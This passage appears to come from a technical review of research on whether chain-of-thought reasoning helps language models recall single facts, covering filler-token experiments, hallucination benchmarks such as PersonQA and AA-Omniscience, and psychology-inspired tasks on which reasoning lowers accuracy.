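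GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions on about 35% of the facts it encoded, but it failed in both directions on only about 8%. It could therefore recall most of the facts it missed when the question was reversed. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of the team's 104 tests.

Reasoning narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts for 8 of the 13 models and the gap between directions for 9. The Gemma models were exceptions in both cases.

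### Varied answers, inference or better recall

The team considered three explanations for why reasoning helps with facts that need no working out.

One possible explanation is that reasoning only makes the answers more varied. A model that gets the Oasis question wrong eight times out of eight without reasoning might give several different answers when it reasons, and two of them might be right. This would raise pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, but it wouldn't make the model right most of the time. The team therefore counted how many questions each model would get right at least once in eight attempts, at least twice, and so on up to nearly every time.

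Reasoning improved six reasoning models at every level of consistency, so more varied answers can't be the main reason they improved. With chain-of-thought prompting, the three larger Gemma models were more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right consistently, which is what more varied answers would produce. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The researchers suspect that better recall depends on training a model to reason, but they acknowledge that the model families also differ in size, data and other training.

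Another explanation is that the model infers the answer from related facts. It might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, then infer that Oasis played their first gig there. If so, reasoning should help whether or not the model has stored the fact about the first gig. The team found that reasoning recovered far more of the facts the model had stored than of those it hadn't, so they favour a third explanation, that reasoning helps the model retrieve a fact it has already stored.

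The evidence for this is good but not decisive. A model that never learned where Oasis first played may know little else about the band's early days, so inference would also work better on encoded facts, as the team concede. The strongest models also have few unencoded facts to compare, with only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini gives a better test because it has about 360. Reasoning recovered 19% of those and 52% of the encoded facts the model didn't know directly.

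Finally, the team argues that their questions need only one fact, so a model doesn't need to infer anything. But a model could still use inference to narrow down the candidates. Inference and recall may be hard to separate in practice, because a chain of thought about Manchester clubs could supply premises for a deduction or simply prime the model to recall the right name. Gekhman and colleagues, writing the same year, attribute the gain to extra computation and to this kind of priming.

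If these results come mostly from inference, they would fit the view that the number of dependent steps determines how much chain-of-thought prompting helps, since the model would be combining several facts. That view does not obviously explain better retrieval of a single fact. Neither inference nor better retrieval fits the view that written reasoning helps only by executing a symbolic plan.

### Why reasoning models may state more falsehoods

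Other evidence seems to suggest the opposite. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a document describing how it tested them (OpenAI, 2025). Both models stated falsehoods more often than the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table gives OpenAI's percentages for PersonQA and for SimpleQA, which has short factual questions on many subjects. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two, assuming those are shares of all questions.

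| Test | Model | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many false answers as o1, but also more correct ones. For every 100 questions, o1 answered 63 and o3 answered 92, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. A model could produce this change without knowing anything new, by guessing on 29 questions it used to decline and getting 12 right. OpenAI also noted that o3 makes more claims overall, though it called for more research into the cause.

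The figures for o4-mini need another explanation, because it gave fewer correct answers than o1 and more false ones. OpenAI expected this, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

None of these comparisons shows what reasoning itself does, since all three models reason before they answer. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models that don't reason first, had false-answer rates of 30% and 19% on PersonQA. The rate for o1 was lower, at 16%.

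*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison by varying how long the same model reasons. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. Grok 3 mini gave fewer false answers when it reasoned for longer, but 93.1% of those that disappeared became refusals rather than correct answers. Longer reasoning evidently changed these models' willingness to answer much more than it changed what they could recall.

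Training seems to affect this willingness too. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks and found significantly more false answers after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found the problem particularly in models that had only one of these two types of training, and better results in models that had both.

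*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, using questions that have no proper answer. The reasoning models were generally more accurate but worse at declining to answer, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in the chain of thought. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that when Qwen3-4B had detected a missing premise in a problem, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. The paper attributes this to training that mostly rewards giving a final answer. Ten further training steps on a single problem cut the rate nearly tenfold, so reasoning evidently doesn't have to cause this behavior.

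*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, also found higher false-answer rates in reasoning models. But allowing them more reasoning didn't raise the rate further, and gpt-oss-20b did better at medium effort than at low effort. At the higher settings, the model often ran out of tokens before finishing, which makes that comparison less reliable.

These results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, because reasoning can help a model retrieve what it knows while its training makes it too ready to answer when retrieval fails. On their WikiProfile benchmark, ungradable answers, including refusals, made up less than 5% of responses, so a greater willingness to guess can't explain gains of 10 to 20 points. With so few refusals, the benchmark also provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

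### False answers in the models of 2026

Newer models show the same trade-off. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

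Published "hallucination rates" are hard to compare because testers define them differently. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience, where the rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals. This measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and a model can score well by refusing nearly everything. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning.

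The benchmark's net score is more informative because it rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and ignores refusals. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave barely more correct answers than incorrect ones. The top score is 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

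That score belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable's score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer the rest. Fable therefore gave about 9 more correct answers and 17 more incorrect ones per 100 questions than Gemini, a tradeoff similar to the one between o1 and o3.

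## How reasoning helps when there are no steps to work out

The question "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" needs only one fact, so it isn't obvious what a chain of thought could add. Extra text of any kind might help, because each token gives the model another forward pass before it answers. Or the content might matter, because writing down related facts makes the missing one easier to retrieve.

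Researchers test whether the content of the reasoning matters by comparing it with filler, which is text without useful content, such as a row of dots. If filler raises accuracy as much as reasoning does, the content can't matter much. For several years, filler seemed to have no effect.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Wei and colleagues ran two tests to find out why their method worked. In the first, the worked examples had a row of dots before each answer, one for each character in the equation that solved the problem. In the second, the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, to check whether reasoning in the prompt simply helps the model retrieve knowledge from training. If so, the order shouldn't matter.

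Neither variant helped on GSM8K, where LaMDA scored 6.5% when it answered directly, 6.4% with dots, 6.1% with the reasoning after the answer and 14.3% with the reasoning first. The pattern was similar on Sports Understanding, which depends more on facts. The scores there, in the same order, were 59.5%, 61.6%, 63.0% and 85.8%. The team concluded that extra computation doesn't by itself explain the success of chain-of-thought prompting, and that written reasoning does more than activate knowledge.

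These conclusions are better supported for arithmetic than for recall. The equation for the cafeteria problem, 23 − 20 + 6, has 11 characters including spaces, so the model got about a dozen dots where a chain of thought would have had a few dozen words. In the second test, the model explained its answer only after giving it, so nothing it recalled in the explanation could affect the answer. The only reasoning before the answer was in the worked examples, which were about other questions. A model might still answer better if it wrote down related facts first.

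In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues used much more filler. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing each chain of thought with dots. The longest rows of dots had as many tokens as the longest of 100 chains the model had written for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on two. But there was little improvement for the dots to reproduce, because real chains of thought changed accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction on every benchmark except AQuA, an algebra benchmark, where they raised it by 15 points.

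### Models trained to use filler

A model may have to learn to use filler. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters with a meaningless pause token. They scattered it through the pretraining text, then added 10 or 50 copies after each question during fine-tuning and testing. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks, including two that test factual recall. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer, but rose only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K.

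When pauses were introduced only during fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and less common. Plain dots did not help a model with ordinary training. More pauses weren't always better. On GSM8K, 10 pauses worked best, and 50 removed the gain.

Pause tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but not more steps in a row. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a task that suits parallel work. The model gets a list of digit pairs and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in both places, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. At each pause token, a dot, the model can add two entries, and in the next layer it can check whether a third brings the total to zero.

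A transformer with 34 million parameters learned to do this perfectly with dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. But the model learned to use the dots only if its training data also contained chains of thought that split the task into independent pieces. Training on chains whose later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most written reasoning, did not work. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

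### Three models with thinking on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Thinking to Recall*, using simple facts and newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B all have a thinking mode, so the researchers could compare how well each model recalled the same knowledge with and without reasoning.

One of their two benchmarks was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, of which 903 are single-hop. The other was a set of 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. Its questions ask which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and who someone is married to. The wording is always simple, so any difficulty should come from recalling the fact.

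The team sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct and *k* is 10. Drawing ten answers leaves 90 behind. The chance that both correct ones are among those left behind is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. For the same question, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@100 is 1.

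At large *k*, pass@*k* measures whether a model can reach an answer at all. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both benchmarks, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled. If reasoning only made reachable answers more frequent, the gap should have shrunk at large *k*. For example, if reasoning raised the number of correct answers in 100 samples from 2 to 20, pass@1 would rise from 0.02 to 0.20, but pass@100 would be 1 with or without reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives models access to answers that are effectively out of reach without it.

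More varied answers could also produce a widening gap. Pass@*k* can't rule this out, but the consistency check that Calderon and colleagues used can. For Qwen3-32B, the model that gained most, the sampling settings may also have exaggerated the gap. Following its developer's advice, the team sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together had 80% of the probability with thinking off and 95% with it on. The stricter limit removes unlikely answers, including correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes, and its accuracy on a single try also rose.

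The team also compared simple questions with complex ones, which the benchmark labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. If the gain came from breaking questions into parts, the complex questions should have gained more, but there was no sign of this. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team couldn't be confident that reasoning helped with the complex questions at all. There were few complex questions, and they may have differed from the simple ones in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence against the idea that reasoning helps by breaking questions into parts.

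### Separating extra computation from related facts

To find out what was helping, the team replaced the chain of thought with other text and had the model answer again. They did this only with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Thinking mode | Text the model has before it answers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Direct answer |
| On | Its own chain of thought | The full effect of reasoning |
| On | "Let me think." repeated to the length of that chain | Extra computation without content |
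| On | "Let me think." once | The effect of the mode itself |
| On | A list of facts taken from the chain | Content with much less text |
| Off | The same list, supplied in the prompt | Content without the thinking mode |
| On or off | An empty phrase repeated to the length of the list | The extra computation a list allows |

With the repeated phrase, accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Some of this gain could come from the thinking mode itself, if Google had trained the model more heavily in that mode. But the repeated phrase also beat the single one, and since these two conditions differ only in length, this comparison is the best evidence that extra computation helps a model recall a fact.

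On the question about Pennington, the model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct answer, with thinking on. Its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. Repeating "Let me think." to a similar length also produced 2018, while using the phrase once produced a wrong answer. One case is weak evidence because answers vary from sample to sample, but it shows how a chain with no relevant facts could still help.

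On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning across the range of *k*, though the difference on a single try seems small. Accuracy with real reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, in an analysis that left out a few questions from each. If those figures are close to the full results, filler produced most of the gain in single-try accuracy, and the content of the reasoning mattered more for answers that the model reaches only occasionally.

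The fact lists tested whether the content of the reasoning helped. Another model extracted concrete statements from each chain of thought and dropped any that only repeated the question. It then removed statements that gave away either the correct answer or the answer the original model had chosen. These lists worked better than filler of the same length, whether thinking was on or off. On EntityQuestions with thinking on, a short list did as well as the full chain of thought.

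The team's main example asks for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla, but with thinking on it listed ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. When the team removed the statement about the tenth king from its reasoning and gave the model the rest with thinking off, it still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

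Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) compares it to spreading activation in human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. A question about a book's author would illustrate this better than the Nepal example, because it involves no counting. To find the tenth king in a line, a person would probably count through the first nine, and a list of those nine reduces the question to who came next. That looks more like a procedure with steps than like priming.

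The experiment shows that the facts help, but it doesn't show how. A model could infer the answer from them. It could also recognise the answer in the list, since the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question and left other mentions of it. Models often choose correctly among options when they can't produce the answer on their own, so a list of candidates might be enough. The team partly tested this by removing every statement that mentioned the answer. The lists then helped less, but still more than filler, so recognition may explain some of the benefit but not all of it.

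Every comparison was also between related facts and an empty phrase. Testing a list of true facts about another subject would show whether the facts have to be related to the question. With thinking off, the empty phrase was "There is no factual information in the context", which is a slightly odd choice for meaningless text because it makes a claim about the context.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, later trained one model to add linking facts to an incomplete set of retrieved ones, while a second, unchanged model used them to answer the question. They rewarded the first model when the second answered correctly. With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy on the single-hop benchmark TriviaQA from 50.9% to 59.7%, although the training questions were all multi-hop. Since the second model never changed, the improvement must come from the added facts. But on a single-hop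 question the most useful fact to add is the answer itself, and the reward does not penalize the first model for writing it.

The same study includes RECITE, an older method in which a model writes out relevant knowledge from memory before answering. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.6% when answering directly, 51.2% when asked to reason and 57.4% with RECITE. This model's scores suggest that the content of what a model writes before answering matters even without a thinking mode.

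### Errors in the chain of thought

If a model relies on facts it writes down itself, false ones could mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in all 100 chains for each question. They excluded chains with no facts and chains with facts the checker couldn't judge. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

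Hard questions probably explain much of this difference, since a model with little information about an obscure musician will get both the background and the answer wrong. The checker may also have made the difference larger, because it was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so true but obscure facts could count as errors. The team verified 20 of the checker's labels by hand and found them all correct, but there would be about a 12% chance of that even if one label in ten were wrong.

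They therefore also compared chains with errors to clean chains within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy after chains with errors against accuracy after clean chains and fitted a straight line, which should have a slope of 1 if errors made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the EntityQuestions line passes through zero, accuracy on a question that the model gets right 60% of the time after clean chains would drop to about 52% after chains with errors. That drop of about 8 points is much smaller than the overall gap of 39 points.

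Even this may be too high. When a point's position on the horizontal axis rests on as few as ten chains, it is partly noise, which flattens a fitted line even if there is no real effect. The comparison also doesn't show that the errors cause the wrong answers, because a chain that starts with the wrong person will tend to contain both errors and a wrong answer. To test the cause, researchers would have to insert false facts into good chains. Lanham and colleagues did something similar on multiple-choice benchmarks, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. This often changed the answer on AQuA but rarely on easy school science questions, where the model seemed to rely little on what it had written. The result for free-form questions about obscure facts may not match either.

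The team then asked how much accuracy would improve if a model could favour chains with correct facts. The table gives the expected accuracy, in percent, from picking a chain at random from each group.

| Chains to choose from | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The paper reports improvements of 12.2% and 5.1% in the last row relative to the first, which are gains of 3.4 and 2.9 percentage points. Checking every fact makes little sense as a practical method, because a system that can search the web to do so could look up the answer instead. Someone with 100 samples could also take the most common answer, as in the majority voting of 2022. The team suggest using the finding in training, by rewarding models for chains whose facts are correct.

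### Why filler failed in 2022 and works now

Gekhman and colleagues raise the possibility that training a model to reason also teaches it to use the extra tokens, whatever they contain. This would fit their results, but some models without such training also benefit from filler tokens.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models math problems to answer immediately, with or without a row of numbers after the problem. Including the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems, and dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well as filler. The earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or from repeats of the problem was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, before the first reasoning models. Newer models don't always benefit, and the kind of extra text can matter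 a great deal. On generated arithmetic, filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 43.2% to 56.8% but did nothing for four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem ten times raised that score to 68.3%.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models whose developers had not used reinforcement learning to make them reason. On sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3 got 54% right without filler and about 72% with 100 or more filler items. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

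Because these models are open, the team could examine their internal states. They could read the recalled number, such as Mozart's age, at the filler positions. They then replaced the model's internal state at those positions with the state from a question about a different fact. The answer to that other question typically rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The filler positions evidently hold recalled facts that the model then uses.

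This is good evidence for the extra-computation explanation, but the tasks all required more than recall. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable and only the sum was missing. In those cases the model had retrieved the facts but failed at the addition. Some of the benefit of filler on such tasks may come from better arithmetic, which would not explain why filler helps with a question like the one about Pennington.

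The amount of filler also differs between the old and new experiments. A dozen dots may have been too few in 2022, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash kept improving up to about 2,000 tokens of filler. But the amount doesn't explain the failure in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues matched the filler to the length of real chains of thought.

The type of question may matter as well. GSM8K problems need several steps in order, and a model can't write intermediate results in filler. Searching memory for a single fact might be easier to do in parallel. This can't be the whole explanation, because filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, while the same family of models gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions.

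None of the early tests on large models asked for a single fact without answer options, so we don't know whether filler would have failed on such questions in 2022. Testing an older model on SimpleQA-Verified with a few hundred tokens of filler would show whether the newer results differ because the models have changed or only because the questions have.

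## Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Even where written reasoning helps on average, it turns some right answers into wrong ones. On a few kinds of task, these losses outweigh the improvements. For example, written reasoning lowered the accuracy of GPT-3 and Codex on CommonsenseQA, PaLM on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a small Qwen model on programming tasks. There is a psychological reason to expect a pattern in these seemingly scattered exceptions, because people also do worse at some tasks when they have to put their thinking into words.

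### Six tasks from psychology

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this research to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy. They chose six kinds of task on which verbal thinking makes people less accurate and, for each, built a much larger version of one well-known experiment to test models. They presented the paper, *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

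"Mind Your Step (by Step)" examines six tasks on which thinking makes people do worse, but it did not predict that all six effects would carry over to models. In three of the tasks, the harm seemed to come from language itself or from a tendency to generalise too readily, which models might share. In the other three, it seemed to come from limits or abilities particular to people, such as a small working memory.

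### Artificial grammars and faces

In an artificial grammar, a string of letters is valid if a path through a small network produces it, one letter per step. People who study valid strings can often recognise new ones without being able to explain how, and they do worse when they have to put the pattern into words.

Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars and used them to make 4,400 yes-or-no problems. Each prompt gave 15 valid strings from one grammar and asked whether a new string was also valid. The new string was either valid or had one letter changed, and guessing would score 50%.

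In the second task, face recognition, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five other images. The team generated the images so that all the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair. Guessing would score 20%. These are the scores, in percent, of the four models that did both tasks.

| Model | Grammars, direct | Grammars, with reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, with reasoning |
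|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 |

Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered the accuracy of four Llama models on the grammars by 2 to 9 points. It lowered the accuracy of two smaller vision models on the faces by 2 and 3 points, but both scored below 20% with or without it, often because they answered that all the images showed the same person.

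The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is between two different models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same problems when answering directly. The paper used GPT-4o for comparison because o1-preview's reasoning couldn't be switched off. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 23.1 points lower with chain-of-thought prompting than with direct answers.

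GPT-4o's direct score of 94.0% on the 440 problems is also oddly high, since its score on a random sample of that size should usually be within about 3 points of its overall 87.5%. In another test on a subset, GPT-4o again scored 94.0% when answering directly, but 62.5% with a chain of thought. If this was the same subset, using a chain of thought with GPT-4o accounts for about 31 of the 36 points, and the change of model adds only about 5.

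In one case, GPT-4o's reasoning led it to wrongly reject the string DGBDQC. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters and this one had six, but the examples included FDXDC and FDMQQR, which have five and six letters. An invented fact can mislead a model in a similar way on a recall question.

Answering directly may avoid this problem. Changing one letter often creates a pair of neighbouring letters that appears in none of the examples, and a forward pass could check for that across all 15 examples in parallel. The team didn't test whether models do this. They found that the loss in accuracy persisted with simpler grammars, and that a method that explores several lines of reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2 points.

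The psychological explanation for faces, according to Liu and colleagues' conference poster, is that people describe separate features, but recognition depends more on how those features are arranged. The parallel with models is imperfect because people in the original experiment had to remember the face they had described, while a model still has the image available when it answers. Even so, describing the face may draw the model towards features that all the candidates share.

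### Rules with exceptions

In the third task, the model had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to. It guessed, received feedback, and went through the list again, up to 15 times, until it got every vehicle right in one pass. One feature matched the category for 80% of the vehicles, three were irrelevant, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model could look for a general rule, which would fail on the exceptions, or remember which plate went with which category.

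All earlier guesses and feedback stayed in the prompt, so after one pass it contained every answer. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn a list with direct answers and 12.5 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the average from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, which is what the 80% rule would give.

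Liu and colleagues' one change to the original experiment was to have the models reason before each guess, whereas people had explained each category after receiving feedback. With a strongly worded prompt to match licence plates, models that reasoned did as well as those that answered directly. Evidently, reasoning had led the models to choose the wrong strategy, though they could still carry out the right one when told to use it.

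### Where models did not share the human problem

The other three tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model had to say whether two statements contradicted each other, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at this after explaining how both statements could be true. But on one set of statements, where guessing would score 50%, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. The team point out that the people had no training in logic, whereas the models' training data contains a great deal of it. Sprague and colleagues would also predict a large gain on a logic task.

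Another task showed two cups of different sizes, one containing water. The model had to choose how much water the other cup needed so that both would start to spill at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models probably have no motor imagination for reasoning to disrupt, and all five scored between 31% and 42% with or without reasoning. The task had only 100 problems, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

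In the last task, the model chose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 features. People in the original study saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose badly when they deliberated. A model can reread the statements and add up the good and bad points. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the apartments were in quality. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest set, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

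To check whether their approach beat picking tasks at random, the team compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' data. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from those comparisons, and none had a larger average loss in accuracy than their own results. This test overstates the certainty because it treats the 50 results as independent, when they come from only six tasks. Psychology seems a good place to look for harmful cases, but half of the tasks drawn from it showed no consistent harm.

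### Sentiment and commonsense with thinking on and off

Newer models whose thinking can be switched on and off allow a cleaner comparison than o1-preview and GPT-4o did. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tested seven such open models, with thinking on and off, on labelling the sentiment of film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five, and social-media posts with 27 emotions. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies the label wrongly. The table shows how turning thinking on changed F1 when the prompt had no examples.

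| Model | 2 labels | 5 labels | 27 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 |
| Magistral 24B | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 |

Thinking helped six of the seven models with fine-grained emotions. With two or five labels, scores rose by about half a point on average, so these results don't show that thinking generally harms simple sentiment analysis. The evidence of harm is stronger when the prompt includes examples. With the best number of examples for each mode, thinking lowered the average score by 3.0 points on five labels and 0.3 on two, but raised it by 3.4 on 27 labels.

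The paper's most striking figure, a loss of 19.9 points on film reviews, again comes from comparing two different models. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scored 97.9. With examples, both scored 99.3. R1 could clearly recognise a positive review, so its low score without examples may reflect trouble with the instructions or the output format.

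Huang and Wang also read the models' outputs. On clearly positive reviews, the reasoning often brought up a minor complaint, such as a weak subplot, and this occasionally changed the verdict. For emotions, the same weighing of details could help the model tell disappointment from sadness. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how often this happened. The three sets of texts also differ in subject and style, so the number of labels may not fully explain the pattern.

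*BrainBench* (2026) reports a similar split within commonsense questions. Extended thinking helped when the model had to set aside a literal reading and consider what someone meant. It lowered accuracy on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right but the model abandoned it while reasoning.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer on questions about what people believe or intend. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced these failures, which suggests that some of the extra reasoning caused errors. The correlation alone would not show this, because models may also think longer about harder questions.

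### Visual judgements

Reasoning seems to help least on tasks that depend on seeing something correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The main score is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, so even occasional mistakes lower it sharply.

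The team ran each model at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort they tested. The table gives this score, in percent, for five of the models. The mathematical questions include sorting, editing text and following rules.

| Model | Mathematical, low effort | Mathematical, high effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
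| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.8 | 87.0 | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.1 | 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

Across all 18 models, higher effort added an average of 23 points on mathematical questions and less than 4 on vision questions. Eight models did worse on vision at high effort, mostly by under 5 points. Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14 points, but each of its scores has a margin of error of about 13 points because there are only 51 families of vision questions.

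Most of these comparisons are between less and more reasoning, because models usually reason a little even at low effort. Gemini 4 Argon is an exception, since its reported thinking-token count at low effort was zero, yet it did as well on vision as at high effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older model, benefited from a little reasoning. Its vision score rose from 14.9% with no thinking tokens to 30.5% at low effort, but did not improve further at high effort, where it scored 29.2%.

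Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The largest groups were errors about position or direction and errors in counting. A second model gave 72%. If a model misreads an image at the start, further reasoning will usually build on the mistake.

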